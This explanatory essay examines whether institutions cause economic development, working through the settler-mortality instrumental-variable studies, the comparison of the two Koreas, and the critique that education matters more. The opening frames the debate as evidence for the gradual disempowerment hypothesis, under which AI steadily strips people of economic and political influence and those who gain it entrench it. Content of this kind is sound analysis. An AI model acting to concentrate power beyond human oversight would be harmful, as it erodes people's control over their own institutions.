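# Do institutions cause development? The empirical disputes and what they mean for forecasts of AI-driven disempowerment

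## What the claim is and how economists test it

Institutions are the formal and informal rules that govern political power and economic life in a society. Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, argue that these rules are the main reason some countries are rich and others poor, and that bad rules tend to last because they enrich the people with the power to change them. Some forecasts about artificial intelligence follow the same pattern. The gradual disempowerment hypothesis is that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their contribution, and that whoever gains that influence can use it to keep it. Does the historical evidence that bad institutions cause poverty and perpetuate themselves justify using that pattern to predict what AI will do to political power?

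In *Nobel Lecture*, Acemoglu (2025) compares present decisions about AI with the onset of European colonialism and the uneven spread of industrial technology in the nineteenth century. He sees all three as disruptions in which small differences between societies can have large effects later. Whether such parallels can support a forecast depends first on how well the historical claim holds up, which economists have disputed for more than twenty years. Much of the dispute concerns one statistical method, which takes only a little arithmetic to follow.

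### Causes and institutions

Acemoglu calculates that average income per person in the twelve richest countries is about 63 times the average in the eleven poorest. Part of the explanation is that rich countries invest more, school their people for longer and use better technology. Economists call these the proximate causes of income. They leave most of the puzzle unsolved, because they don't explain why poor countries do not invest, educate their people and adopt better technology until they catch up. Douglass North and Robert Thomas argued in 1973 that innovation, education and the rest "are not causes of growth; they are growth", a line that *Institutions as a Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2005) quotes with approval.

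A fundamental cause of development explains why countries differ in their proximate causes. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that geography and culture may also matter, but they claim that institutions are the major source of these differences. This is a claim about the size of institutions' effect, so a critic can accept evidence that secure property rights do some good and still reject it.

Johnson (2025), in *Nobel Lecture*, calls institutions inclusive when they give the vast majority of people strong economic and political rights, and extractive when they concentrate power and opportunity in a few hands. Secure property alone does not make institutions inclusive. Acemoglu gives the example of colonial Barbados, where English planters held their plantations and the people they enslaved quite securely, while most of the population had no right even to their own labour. Acemoglu also counts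 the way officials interpret and enforce a law as part of the institution, so statutes alone do not determine whether an institution is inclusive.

Acemoglu and colleagues define good economic institutions by how widely a society spreads secure property rights and access to resources, and then ask whether growth follows. If they defined good institutions as whatever institutions produce growth, the theory would be true by definition. They measure institutions with a private company's ratings of how well countries protect investments against expropriation, or seizure by the government. They concede that these ratings, from Political Risk Services, are an imperfect measure.

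Acemoglu and colleagues argue that a society can keep rules that make it poor because of a vicious circle in which concentrated power creates extractive rules, the rules enrich the powerful, and the wealth preserves their power. Medieval kings taxed at will, defaulted on their debts and handed resources to their allies. This discouraged everyone else from investing, but it left the crown with a large share of the country's wealth and the means to stay in charge. A bargain in which the king protects the merchants' property and taxes the proceeds fails because neither side can enforce it. Nobody can hold the king to his promise while he has the power to break it, and if he gives up that power, he can't hold the merchants to their promise to compensate him. The circle can break, as it did in seventeenth-century England, where overseas trade helped enrich merchants and gentry until they could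 field armies that beat the king's. Acemoglu accordingly says that the framework can produce strong persistence but doesn't have to.

### Why the correlation proves little

Countries with better institutions are richer. When Acemoglu plots income per person against the World Bank's rule-of-law index, which runs from roughly −2 to 2, the index statistically accounts for 56 percent of the variation in log income. Each extra point on the index is associated with an income about two and a half times as high.

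That pattern would appear whether institutions caused prosperity or prosperity caused institutions. Courts, police and an honest civil service cost money, and a richer country can better afford them. Frankel (2024), in *This Year's Nobel Laureates Showed How Institutions Can Promote Prosperity*, points to South Korea, which climbed the World Bank's institutional rankings during its democratization, after its economy had begun growing rapidly.

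Or some third factor may drive both institutions and income. Montesquieu believed that heat made people lazy and also unfit for democracy. Acemoglu and colleagues find the theory unrealistic and condescending, but they use it to illustrate the problem. If anything like it were true, hot countries would have both low incomes and despotic governments, and institutions would correlate strongly with income even if they had no effect on it. Researchers can adjust for climate, religion or colonial history, but not for factors they haven't thought of or measured.

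Random errors in rating a country's institutions bias the result in the opposite direction, making institutions look less important than they are. So the simple correlation may overstate or understate the effect of institutions, and we can't tell which from its strength.

### An instrument, with invented numbers

The cleanest test would be an experiment that assigned institutions to countries at random. Since economists can't run one, they look in history for an instrument, which is a variable that shifts the suspected cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. The best-known instrument in this field is settler mortality, the estimated yearly number of deaths per thousand Europeans in a colony. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson introduced it in 2001, reasoning that Europeans settled and built inclusive institutions mainly where they could expect to survive.

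Suppose there are only two kinds of colony, with these invented averages today:

| | Institutions score | Log income |
|---|---|---|
| Low-mortality colonies | 8 | 9 |
| High-mortality colonies | 6 | 7 |
| Difference | 2 | 2 |

Log income is the natural logarithm of yearly income per person, so 9 stands for about $8,100 and 7 for about $1,100. Low mortality goes with 2 extra points of institutions and 2 extra points of log income. If the whole income gap came about through institutions, the effect of one point of institutions is

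(9 − 7) / (8 − 6) = 1.

One point on the institutions scale multiplies income by about 2.7. When an instrument sorts cases into two groups like this, statisticians call the ratio the Wald estimator (Lal, Lockhart and colleagues, 2023, *How Much Should We Trust Instrumental Variable Estimates in Political Science?*). When the instrument varies by degrees, as real death rates do, researchers get the same kind of ratio from regressions. The denominator, which is 2 here, is the effect of the instrument on institutions and is called the first stage.

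Using settler deaths rules out the most direct form of reverse causation, because income today cannot have changed how many Europeans died of yellow fever two centuries ago. The ratio also leaves out any differences in countries' institutions that are unrelated to settler deaths.

Now suppose that settlers also brought human capital, meaning education, skills and knowledge, and passed it on. Say that 0.8 of the 2-point income gap comes from this human capital and would exist whatever the institutions. Institutions then account for only 1.2 points, so their true effect is 1.2 / 2 = 0.6, and one point of institutions multiplies income by about 1.8. The instrument still gives an estimate of 1, and the error can't be detected from the table.

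The general rule takes one line of algebra. The income gap between the two groups equals the first stage times the true effect, plus whatever the instrument does to income by other routes, its direct effect. Dividing through by the first stage gives

estimate = true effect + (direct effect / first stage).

In the example, 0.6 + 0.8/2 = 1.

### What the exclusion restriction asks for

The exclusion restriction is the assumption that the direct effect in this formula is zero. With a single instrument, the data alone cannot test it, as Lee (2026) explains in *Profiled Anderson–Rubin Test*. The data give the income gap and the first stage, which determine only a combination of the true effect and the direct effect. In the invented colonies, any pair of values fits if twice the true effect plus the direct effect equals 2. The true effect could be 1 with no direct effect, 0.6 with a direct effect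 of 0.8, or zero with a direct effect of 2, which would mean that institutions have no effect on income. Data from more colonies would make the estimates of the two gaps more precise but would not show which pair is correct.

Economists therefore have to argue for the restriction from history. Education that the settlers brought with them violates it, but schooling that inclusive institutions later provided to most people does not, since that is one of the ways institutions raise income. The same literacy rate in 1900 could count for or against the estimate, depending on how it came about. The settlers' political beliefs raise the same difficulty. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2024), these beliefs are not a problem if they mattered by shaping the first institutions, but know-how with an effect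 of its own is a more serious worry. The prize committee thinks it is very hard to tell whether the settlers brought the education or the institutions produced it. It advises readers to take the numerical estimate "with a grain of salt", but still judges that colonial institutions are a key part of the explanation.

The exclusion restriction can fail even if settlers brought nothing with them, because malaria wasn't randomly assigned to colonies. If the climates that killed Europeans also depress harvests today, that effect adds to the income gap and is counted as an effect of institutions, just as schooling is. If a direct effect instead narrows the gap, the estimate comes out too low.

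### Why a weak instrument makes everything worse

Because the formula divides the direct effect by the first stage, the damage depends on how strongly the instrument moves institutions. Keep the true effect at 0.6 and let the first stage shrink:

| First stage | Estimate if the direct effect is 0.1 | Estimate if the direct effect is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.65 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
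| 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.6 |

A direct effect of 0.1, which hardly matters in the top row, more than doubles the answer in the bottom one.

Something like this seems to happen in published research. Lal and colleagues reran 70 instrument designs from three leading political science journals. In 68 of them, the instrument gave a larger effect than the ordinary regression did, and in 24 the effect was at least five times as large. This is odd because researchers usually use an instrument because they fear the ordinary estimate is too high. Among non-experimental studies, the inflation was greater when the first stage was weaker, but this relationship almost vanished among experimental studies. Lal and colleagues say measurement error may play some part, but they mainly blame the instruments' direct effects on the outcome and other flaws in the instruments, which weak first stages magnify.

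The 2001 settler mortality estimate was also larger than the ordinary one. DeLong, in *Contemporary Governance & Contemporary Prosperity & Past Settler Colonialism & Its Ilk*, thinks this puts its defenders in the awkward position of having to accept either that prosperity makes governance markedly worse or that old death rates measure what matters in modern institutions better than ratings by analysts who can observe those institutions now. The second option is more plausible than it sounds if the modern ratings are very noisy. But the formula shows that a positive direct effect, which DeLong's two options leave out, could also explain the larger estimate.

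Even when the exclusion restriction holds, chance can distort the results. Researchers estimate the first stage from a limited number of countries, so when its true value is close to zero, a few unusual countries can halve the estimate, double it or flip its sign, and the estimated effect of the suspected cause changes with it. An instrument is called weak when it is so loosely related to the suspected cause that ordinary estimates and confidence intervals become unreliable. Researchers usually check for this with the first-stage F-statistic, which measures how clearly the first stage stands out from chance, and look for a value above 10. Londschien (2025), in *A statistician's guide to weak-instrument-robust inference in instrumental variables regression*, explains what meeting this threshold means when there is one instrument and one cause. In large samples, the bias is at most a tenth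 of the ordinary regression's, and intervals that should contain the truth 95 percent of the time do so at least 85 percent of the time.

That guarantee is fairly modest, and specialists disagree about how far to trust it. According to *A Practical Guide to Weak Instruments* (2021), the usual significance tests can mislead even with an F in the thousands, because the reported margin of error tends to be smallest in the samples where the estimate is most biased. Lal and colleagues note that Joshua Angrist and Michal Kolesár dissent, and consider the conventional methods reliable with one instrument, one cause and independent errors. Independence is hard to assume in cross-country data, because countries share neighbours, colonizers and sometimes the same mortality figure.

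A safer procedure, the Anderson–Rubin test, starts with a candidate effect, multiplies each group's institutions score by it, and subtracts the result from log income. With a candidate of 1, the low-mortality colonies have 9 − 8 = 1 left over and the high-mortality colonies have 7 − 6 = 1. The remainders do not differ by mortality, so the test does not reject the candidate. A candidate of 0.6 leaves 4.2 and 3.4, and the test rejects it if a gap of 0.8 is too large to be due to chance. When the first stage is near zero, the groups' institutions scores are almost the same, so the subtraction barely changes the income gap and the test may be unable to rule out any effect, however large. Albouy (2008) reports in *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* that confidence intervals for the settler mortality estimate often become infinite in this way once he corrects the data.

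Lee adapts the test for people who doubt the exclusion restriction but would put a limit on the direct effect. A direct effect of 0.8 would account for the leftover gap and make 0.6 the right answer, so 0.6 cannot be ruled out if the limit allows a direct effect of 0.8. In the invented colonies, someone who allows direct effects between −0.8 and 0.8 could not rule out any true effect from 0.6 to 1.4, even before allowing for chance. If the first stage were 0.5 instead of 2, the range would be four times as wide.

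## The case that institutions come first

### The two Koreas

The simplest evidence that Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson offer is a comparison of North and South Korea, which doesn't require an instrumental variable. When Japan's rule over Korea ended in 1945, Soviet forces took control of the north, and the United States backed a separate state in the south. The northern government abolished private property in land and capital and ran the economy by state planning. The south kept private property, and after Park Chung Hee took power in 1961, its government relied on markets and private incentives to industrialize. Acemoglu and colleagues cite the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimate that the two halves had about the same income per person when they separated. By 2000, income per person was $16,100 in the south and $1,000 in the north.

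The usual rival explanations fit Korea poorly. North and South shared a language, a culture, a climate and a disease environment. If anything, the north started ahead, with more minerals, the largest port on the Sea of Japan and most of the heavy industry, although American bombing in the early 1950s probably wiped out much of that lead. Reverse causation doesn't explain the difference either, since foreign armies determined each half's rules regardless of its income.

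The Korean case indicates that very different institutions can open a sixteenfold income gap within about fifty years. Acemoglu and colleagues admit that this falls well short of proving their thesis. Korea is a single, extreme case. Few social scientists doubt that decades of totalitarian planning harm an economy, but one can accept that and still deny that institutions explain why Peru is poorer than Canada. Comparing two countries also can't separate the effects of their institutions from those of other differences, such as their foreign patrons and trading partners.

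It is also not obvious which southern institutions caused the South's growth. South Korea began growing rapidly before it democratized, which Johnson dates to the 1980s. Korea is therefore good evidence that private property and markets promote growth, but much weaker evidence for the broad political rights that the definition of inclusive institutions also requires. The North offers some support for the vicious circle. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that by the 1980s anyone could see that the northern system had failed, and that its leaders kept it because it served them.

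### From settler deaths to present incomes

*The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001) uses a larger sample, Europe's former colonies. It argues that disease kept European settlers out of some colonies, that colonial powers set up extractive institutions where few Europeans settled, and that these institutions survived independence and still hold down incomes today.

The main sample consists of the 64 former colonies for which the economists had data on settler mortality, institutions and income. They measure present institutions by the Political Risk Services rating of protection against expropriation, averaged over 1985 to 1995. On its scale of 0 to 10, the United States scores 10 and Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of Congo, scores 3.5. The company rates the risk to foreign investors, but the economists argue that the risk to domestic investors is very similar. Some of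 the scores are odd. Gambia and India, for example, both score 8.27, which is higher than Chile's score.

Most of the mortality figures come from the historian Philip Curtin, who used the medical records that European armies began to keep systematically after 1815. The rates are yearly deaths per thousand soldiers, assuming each man who died was replaced, so they can exceed 1,000. Mali's rate is 2,940, while Australia and New Zealand have the lowest, 8.55. The Spanish and Portuguese armies kept poor records, so for much of Latin America the economists used the deaths of Catholic bishops, rescaled to be comparable with soldiers' deaths. Albouy disputes many of these choices. The analysis uses the logarithm of mortality so that a doubling counts the same anywhere on the scale and the extreme African rates do not dominate.

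Averages for four groups of colonies, sorted by mortality, show the whole argument at once:

| Settler deaths per 1,000 a year | Colonies | European share of population, 1900 | Constraints on the executive, 1900 (1 to 7) | Protection against expropriation, 1985–95 (0 to 10) | Log income, 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 14 | 32% | 3.7 | 7.9 | 8.9 |
| 65 to 78 | 18 | 26% | 3.4 | 6.5 | 8.4 |
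| 78 to 280 | 17 | 8% | 1.1 | 6.0 | 7.7 |
| 280 or more | 15 | 0.5% | 1.0 | 5.9 | 7.2 |

The link from mortality to settlement is the easiest to believe. In the first year of the Sierra Leone Company, 72 percent of its European settlers died. In 1785, a British committee rejected a plan to send convicts to an island up the Gambia River because too many of them would die there, and the government eventually chose Australia. Colonies with a mortality rate 2.7 times as high (one log point) had, on average, a European share of the population about 11 percentage points lower in 1900.

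Acemoglu says that settlers brought better institutions because they could resist colonial governments. Europeans tried to set up extractive regimes in what became the United States and Australia too, but ordinary settlers could move away to open land, and the authorities were less likely to treat them as brutally as they treated the native population. In Australia, where former jailers owned much of the land, ex-convicts demanded jury trials and elections on the ground that they were British, and eventually got them. These rights were for Europeans, and Johnson notes that indigenous people typically fared no better in settler colonies than in extractive ones.

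The data for this link are less clear than the story. The index of constraints on the executive measures how far other bodies limit a ruler's power, and the economists gave every country that was still a colony in 1900 the lowest possible score. That may be fair, since a governor answering to London or Paris faced few local limits, but it means that the drop from 3.4 to 1.1 in the table is partly a product of the scoring rule. Fifteen of the 18 colonies in the second row are in Latin America and had been independent for decades, so the rule did not apply to them. Scoring each country in its first year of independence instead gives four averages of 4.8, 2.4, 3.1 and 3.4. The healthiest colonies still have the highest average, but among the rest the less healthy groups score higher, the opposite of what the story predicts. Because these scores compare countries in the 1820s with countries in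 the 1960s, the regressions adjust for the time since independence.

Early institutions predict later ones. Constraints on the executive in 1900 account for about 20 percent of the variation in expropriation ratings at the end of the century. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences checked this link with a newer dataset that scores colonies individually instead of giving them all the minimum score. Among 29 countries that were still colonies in 1900, the correlation between property rights in 1900 and in 1990 was 0.67. Other studies have found lasting effects of particular colonial institutions within single countries.

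### The estimate

The last two columns of the table allow the same kind of rough estimate as the one made earlier for the invented colonies. From the top row to the bottom, log income falls by 1.7 and the institutions rating falls by 2.0, so the estimate is 1.7 / 2.0 = 0.85.

The regressions use all 64 countries separately. The first stage is −0.61, so each extra log point of mortality lowers the expropriation rating by 0.61 points, with a standard error (the margin for chance) of 0.13. Mortality accounts for 27 percent of the variation in the ratings. The matching slope for income, which Johnson reports in his lecture, is −0.57. Dividing one by the other gives

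−0.57 / −0.61 ≈ 0.93,

and the published estimate, calculated before rounding, is 0.94, with a standard error of 0.16. The ordinary regression of log income on the rating gives 0.52, with a standard error of 0.06. One extra point of protection thus multiplies income by about 1.7 according to the ordinary regression and by about 2.6 according to the instrumented one.

For example, Nigeria's rating is about 5.6 and Chile's about 7.8, roughly the 25th and 75th percentiles of the sample, and both countries lie almost exactly on the regression line.

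| | Log income gap | Chile's income as a multiple of Nigeria's |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression: 0.52 × 2.2 | 1.14 | 3.1 |
| Instrumented estimate: 0.94 × 2.2 | 2.07 | 7.9 |
| Actual gap in 1995 | 2.53 | 12.5 |

The 2001 article describes the instrumented result as a "7-fold" increase for Nigeria because it counts the gain on top of Nigeria's existing income. Either way, institutions would explain about four-fifths of the gap in log income. The economists call this an upper bound, since part of the difference between the two ratings may be error. A 2000 working paper attributed about three-quarters of income differences across former colonies to institutions, and Johnson now says 50 to 70 percent.

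They tested the result by leaving out groups of countries, in particular the Neo-Europes (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), where European settlers became the majority.

| Colonies included | Income slope | First stage | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 64 | −0.57 | −0.61 | 0.94 |
| 60, without the Neo-Europes | −0.50 | −0.39 | 1.28 |
| 37, without Africa | −0.70 | −1.20 | 0.58 |

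The effect remains statistically significant in both smaller samples, and the economists conclude that neither the Neo-Europes nor Africa drives it. That is a fair answer to anyone who suspects that institutions have no effect, but the size of the effect is less certain. One point of protection multiplies income by 1.8 in the sample without Africa and by 3.6 in the one without the Neo-Europes. The link between mortality and income is fairly steady across the samples, so the difference comes mostly from the first stage, which estimates the link between mortality and protection.

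The four-group table suggests why. The average rating drops by 1.4 points between the healthiest group and the second, but by only 0.6 from the second group to the fourth, even though income falls by another 1.2 log points. Much of the first-stage relationship therefore comes from the healthiest colonies. Without the Neo-Europes, the first-stage F-statistic falls from about 22 to 9, just under the usual threshold of 10. Within Africa, the first stage is considerably weaker and the estimated effect of institutions is no longer significant.

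### Why the instrumented estimate is larger

The instrument was supposed to remove an overstatement, yet the estimate rises from 0.52 to 0.94.

The economists attribute the difference to measurement error, which biases the ordinary estimate towards zero. This error includes careless ratings, but also whatever the ratings leave out. Expropriation risk is one part of what they call a "cluster of institutions" that includes independent courts and equal access to education, and incomes in 1995 also depend on the institutions of earlier decades. A rating of one feature over eleven years is bound to be a poor stand-in for all of these. If noise were the only problem, it would have to make up about 45 percent of the variation in the ratings to shrink the estimate from 0.94 to 0.52, which isn't absurd given how Gambia scores.

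They also check this by using one imperfect measure of institutions as an instrument for another. If the errors in the two measures are unrelated, this removes the effect of noise, but not of reverse causation or omitted factors. Using constraints on the executive as the instrument for the expropriation rating gives 0.87, close to the settler mortality estimate, so they conclude that noise is large enough to explain the difference.

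The check makes their reading plausible but can't establish it. The estimate of 0.87 still includes any upward bias that arises because rich countries can afford better institutions. Using settler mortality as an instrument is supposed to remove that bias, yet the estimate doesn't fall. The bias may have been small, or the instrument may have removed it and introduced another, as critics suspect when they say the exclusion restriction fails. Both estimates have standard errors of 0.16, which are too large to distinguish between these possibilities.

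The formula from the previous section shows how large the failure would have to be. If the true effect were 0.52, the figure from the ordinary regression, the direct effect of mortality on income would be (0.94 − 0.52) × −0.61, or about −0.26. A colony with 2.7 times another's settler mortality would then have to be about 23 percent poorer today for reasons unrelated to its present institutions. That is a little under half of the relationship between mortality and income, and other routes would have to account for all of it if institutions had no effect.

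Disease is the most obvious other route, and the 2001 article discusses it the most. Malaria and yellow fever caused about 80 percent of European deaths in the tropics, but adults who had grown up with these diseases usually had some immunity. Local troops serving with the British army in Bengal and Madras died at rates of 11 and 13 per thousand a year, slightly below the 15 per thousand among British troops in Britain. British troops in Bengal and Madras died at rates of 70 to 170 per thousand. Settler mortality is therefore a poor guide to how sick local adults were, as the argument requires. The troops' death rates are much weaker evidence about children, who accounted for most malaria deaths, or about the climate's effect on farming.

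The economists also tried to test statistically whether mortality affected income directly. They used the European share of the population in 1900 as the instrument in place of mortality, then added mortality to the income equation. Its coefficient was −0.07 with a standard error of 0.17, so they found no sign of a direct effect. But the test assumes that European settlement is itself a valid instrument. If settlers raised incomes by bringing education with them, settlement and mortality would both be invalid for the same reason, and the test could easily miss the problem. The 2001 article warns that such tests may fail to reject when all the instruments are bad and closely correlated.

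The exclusion restriction could also fail without undermining the institutional thesis. Good institutions in 1900 should have encouraged people to build railways and schools, and some of that investment may still raise incomes whatever has happened to the institutions since. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out that the instrumented estimate then includes the effects of past institutions, so it overstates the effect of present ones. A government that reformed its courts tomorrow would gain less than the estimate of 0.94 implies, even if institutions had caused most of the income gap. This bias matters a good deal when the estimate is used to predict the effect of changing institutions, but it hardly affects the historical claim.

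### Which institutions matter

"Institutions" is a broad word, and the 2001 article treats them largely as a "black box" (its own term). A low risk of expropriation is a result of political arrangements, not a rule that a parliament can pass.

Acemoglu and Johnson's *Unbundling Institutions* (2005) separates the institutions that protect people from expropriation by governments and powerful elites from those that let private citizens enforce contracts with one another. A country can have one without the other. For example, its ruler may respect property while its courts take years to recover a debt. Since both kinds of institution may be a result of prosperity, estimating their effects requires a separate instrument for each. For protection from expropriation, Acemoglu and Johnson used settler mortality and, as an alternative, a colony's population density in 1500. For contract enforcement,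 they used the legal system that the colonizer brought, because countries with English common law tend to have simpler court procedures than countries with French civil law.

"Unbundling Institutions", by Acemoglu and Johnson, finds that protection from expropriation had a large effect on long-run income and investment. After accounting for expropriation, it finds that contract enforcement had little effect on either, although it did influence the form that finance takes. Acemoglu and Johnson's explanation is that people can work around bad courts. A lender can charge more or deal only with people he knows, and, as Johnson points out in his lecture, a firm that can't rely on its suppliers can make the parts itself. Private arrangements like these can't protect a business from expropriation by the state, because the state is supposed to enforce them.

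This makes the thesis more specific, and it fits the vicious circle well because what matters is whether anything restrains the people in power. But it doesn't make the thesis much more secure, since the result for expropriation still depends on conditions that determined where Europeans settled. If settlers' education raised incomes directly, that gain would be attributed to restraints on the state, and the contrast with contract enforcement might look much the same.

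### What the Nobel committee credited

The 2024 prize was for "studies of how institutions are formed and affect prosperity", and the committee's background paper names two contributions. The first is the empirical work on colonies, which the committee also credits with starting the later research on historical persistence. The second is a body of theory on why rulers keep institutions that make their societies poorer, and when they give way. In these models, they usually do so when they face a threat of revolt and cannot make believable promises of reform.

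The committee accepts that the colonial experience had a major impact on long-run prosperity. It is more confident that institutions were a key mechanism than it is in the numerical estimate of 0.94. Much of its support for the mechanism comes from other evidence, above all the finding that colonies that were relatively rich in 1500 tend to be relatively poor now. The committee finds that reversal hard to imagine without extractive institutions. Someone who set the estimate aside could therefore still agree with most of what the committee endorsed, but would have no good estimate of how much of the gap between rich and poor countries institutions explain.

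## The case for education and other things settlers brought

Settlers brought schooling and know-how to the healthier colonies, as well as political demands. Glaeser, La Porta and colleagues (2004), in *Do Institutions Cause Growth?*, argue that this human capital explains the colonies' later prosperity better than their institutions do. They revive the political scientist Seymour Martin Lipset's idea that educated people are more likely to resolve their differences by negotiation and voting than by violence. On this view, a country usually becomes educated and richer first, and better government follows.

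Both camps think people invest only when their property is secure. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson expect that security to come from limits on the ruler's power. Glaeser and colleagues think an unconstrained ruler can also provide it by choosing good policies, and that in poor countries it usually comes about this way.

Glaeser and colleagues attribute South Korea's higher income to its dictators' choice of capitalism. Between 1950 and 1980, North Korea averaged 1.7 and South Korea 2.2 on the seven-point index of constraints on the executive, so both were dictatorships. Yet by 1980 income per person was $1,589 in the South and $768 in the North.

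Part of this disagreement is about words, since Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson count private property as an economic institution no matter who introduced it. But if a dictator can freely choose secure property rights, concentrated power need not lead to extractive rules the way it does in the vicious circle. The next dictator can also reverse that choice.

### Do the ratings measure institutions?

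For Glaeser and colleagues, an institution has to constrain people and it has to last. They find that the usual ratings capture neither quality.

The expropriation rating used in the 2001 article records whether governments have recently seized property. In 1984, the ten countries rated safest included Singapore and the Soviet Union. Iran's rating rose from 1 in 1982 to 9 in 1997 on the ten-point scale, although Glaeser and colleagues know of no significant new constraint on its leaders. The index of constraints on the executive comes closer to measuring such constraints, but it reflects the latest election. Haiti scored 1 until 1989, 6 when Jean-Bertrand Aristide won the presidency in 1990, 1 after his overthrow, 6 or 7 after his return, and 3 by 2000.

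Schooling is much steadier over time than constraints on the executive. Among 50 countries, schooling in 1960 accounts for 73 percent of the variation in schooling in 2000. The equivalent figure for constraints on the executive is 9 percent.

Written rules change less often, but they do not predict prosperity. Glaeser and colleagues find a correlation of 0.71 between income and average constraints on the executive, but only 0.03 between income and a measure of judges' formal independence. This is weaker evidence against Acemoglu's view than it looks, because he treats enforcement as part of an institution and would not expect a constitution's text to predict much.

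Their growth regressions are a more direct challenge. Across 57 countries, they use schooling, constraints on the executive and income in 1960 to predict growth up to 2000, adjusting for climate. Twice as much schooling is associated with growth about 0.7 percentage points a year faster. An extra point on the measure of executive constraints is associated with growth less than 0.1 percentage points faster, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Initial constraints predict growth in the 1980s but in none of the other three decades.

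Acemoglu, Gallego and Robinson (2014), in *Institutions, Human Capital and Development*, give two reasons to discount this result. If institutions raise incomes partly by getting children into school, holding schooling fixed removes part of their effect. And when two causes are correlated, a regression tends to attribute more of the effect to the one that researchers measure more accurately. Haiti's scores illustrate the second problem. They jump with every coup, so they measure lasting institutions poorly and would predict growth badly even if lasting institutions mattered a great deal. However, Glaeser and colleagues also averaged constraints over the previous decade, which should remove some of the noise, and still found no effect on later growth.

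Their criticism of the ratings is convincing, but it also weakens the case for schooling, because bad measures of institutions can't establish either that institutions cause growth or that schooling matters more.

### Schooling as a direct effect

The settler mortality estimate was supposed to avoid the problem of bad measurement. Glaeser and colleagues object that settlement brought people as well as rules, and that mortality predicts schooling better than it predicts institutions. Settler mortality has a correlation of −0.73 with years of schooling in 2000, compared with −0.51 with the expropriation rating and −0.54 with constraints on the executive.

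The bias formula gives an idea of how much of the 2001 estimate of 0.94 could really be the effect of schooling. One log point of mortality lowers the expropriation rating by 0.61 and, in Glaeser and colleagues' data, goes with 1.73 fewer years of schooling. Suppose that this whole gap came from the settlers and none of it from institutions. What remains of the 0.94 then depends on how much a year of schooling is worth:

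| Effect of a year of schooling on log income | Direct effect of mortality through schooling | Remaining effect of institutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | −0.10 | 0.77 |
| 0.10 | −0.17 | 0.66 |
| 0.20 | −0.35 | 0.37 |
| 0.30 | −0.52 | 0.09 |

These figures are rough because the two samples differ a little, and they overstate the problem if institutions led to some of the schooling. If a year of schooling is valued at 0.10, institutions keep about 70 percent of their estimated effect, but at 0.30 they keep almost none.

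Glaeser and colleagues try to estimate the effects of schooling and institutions on income at the same time. This requires two instruments that shift schooling and institutions in different proportions, so they add French legal origin to settler mortality. Among 47 countries, higher mortality lowers both schooling and constraints on the executive, while French law lowers constraints by 1.4 points and barely affects schooling. They estimate that a year of schooling adds 0.79 to log income (standard error 0.28). The estimate for constraints is −0.34 (standard error 0.26), so they find no sign that constraints help.

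There are good reasons to be wary of this result. An effect of 0.79 means that one more year of schooling more than doubles a country's income, which is hard to believe. The coefficients also imply that countries with French law are about 20 percent richer than others with the same mortality and climate, despite their weaker constraints. The estimate for constraints falls below zero because of this contrast, which is only informative if French law has no other effect on income. Acemoglu and colleagues see little reason to assume that, and add that Latin American countries, all coded as French in the data, chose their legal codes after independence. Glaeser and colleagues themselves don't rely heavily on the result, since settlers also brought technology, germs and much else. They conclude that this method cannot tell us what causes growth.

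### Growth under dictators

Evidence from poor countries since 1960 does not depend on colonial death rates. Glaeser and colleagues sorted 89 countries by schooling in 1960 and average democracy score over the next forty years. The 42 least educated countries, where adults averaged less than 2.7 years of schooling, included 28 autocracies and no stable democracies. The 23 most educated included 17 stable democracies and no autocracies. Between 1960 and 1990, the least educated countries spent half their time under autocrats who ruled for at least ten years.

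Poor countries therefore rarely had the option of constrained government, yet some escaped poverty. Autocracies grew by an average of 1.4 percent a year, with a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points, about twice that of stable democracies. Glaeser and colleagues attribute this spread to the dictators' choices. Taiwan and China, like South Korea, grew rapidly under one-party rule, and Taiwan later became a democracy. Glaeser and colleagues don't think it was inevitable that China would move from Mao Zedong, one of the worst dictators for growth, to Deng Xiaoping, one of the best.

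Some of their growth figures fit the argument less well. Among the least educated countries, autocracies grew by only 0.8 percent a year, while countries with democracy scores between 7 and 10 grew by 2.9 percent. The 2.9 percent comes from only 17 country-decades, and the six in which a poorly educated country had a perfect democracy score averaged 0.4 percent, so this isn't good evidence for democracy. But the dictators of poorly educated countries evidently did not choose growth very often. The dictatorships that did grow prove that growth is possible without constraints on the ruler, which refutes a strict version of the institutional thesis, but they don't make dictatorship a promising route out of poverty.

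Glaeser and colleagues also compare each country with itself at five-year intervals. An extra year of schooling predicts a rise of half a point in constraints on the executive over the next five years, but constraints do not predict later gains in schooling. Income doesn't predict better constraints, so the test supports the claim that education improves politics but not the claim that growth does. Acemoglu and colleagues object that the test doesn't adjust for worldwide trends. If schooling and democracy both rise across the world, a regression can show a link between them even if neither affects the other. In related work that did adjust for such trends, Acemoglu and other colleagues found no effect of schooling on democracy.

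### Evidence from regions and from settler populations

Comparing regions of the same country removes any difference between national governments. Gennaioli, La Porta and colleagues (2012), in *Human Capital and Regional Development*, collected data on 1,569 regions in 110 countries. Schooling alone accounts for 38 percent of the variation in income within countries. An index of institutions, available for about 500 of the regions, accounts for none of it. After adjusting for geography and population, an extra year of schooling goes with about 32 percent more income (0.28 in logs). Gennaioli, La Porta and Shleifer (2014), in *Growth in Regions*, report that human capital and geography also shape how fast regions grow.

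Gennaioli and colleagues warn against reading the 0.28 as the effect of schooling, because educated people move to productive regions and rich regions can afford more schools. To check the second problem, they use the schooling of people over 65, most of whom left school long before any recent boom, and get 0.25. That makes recent growth an unlikely explanation, but a lasting advantage such as a good harbour could have kept a region both richer and better schooled for a century.

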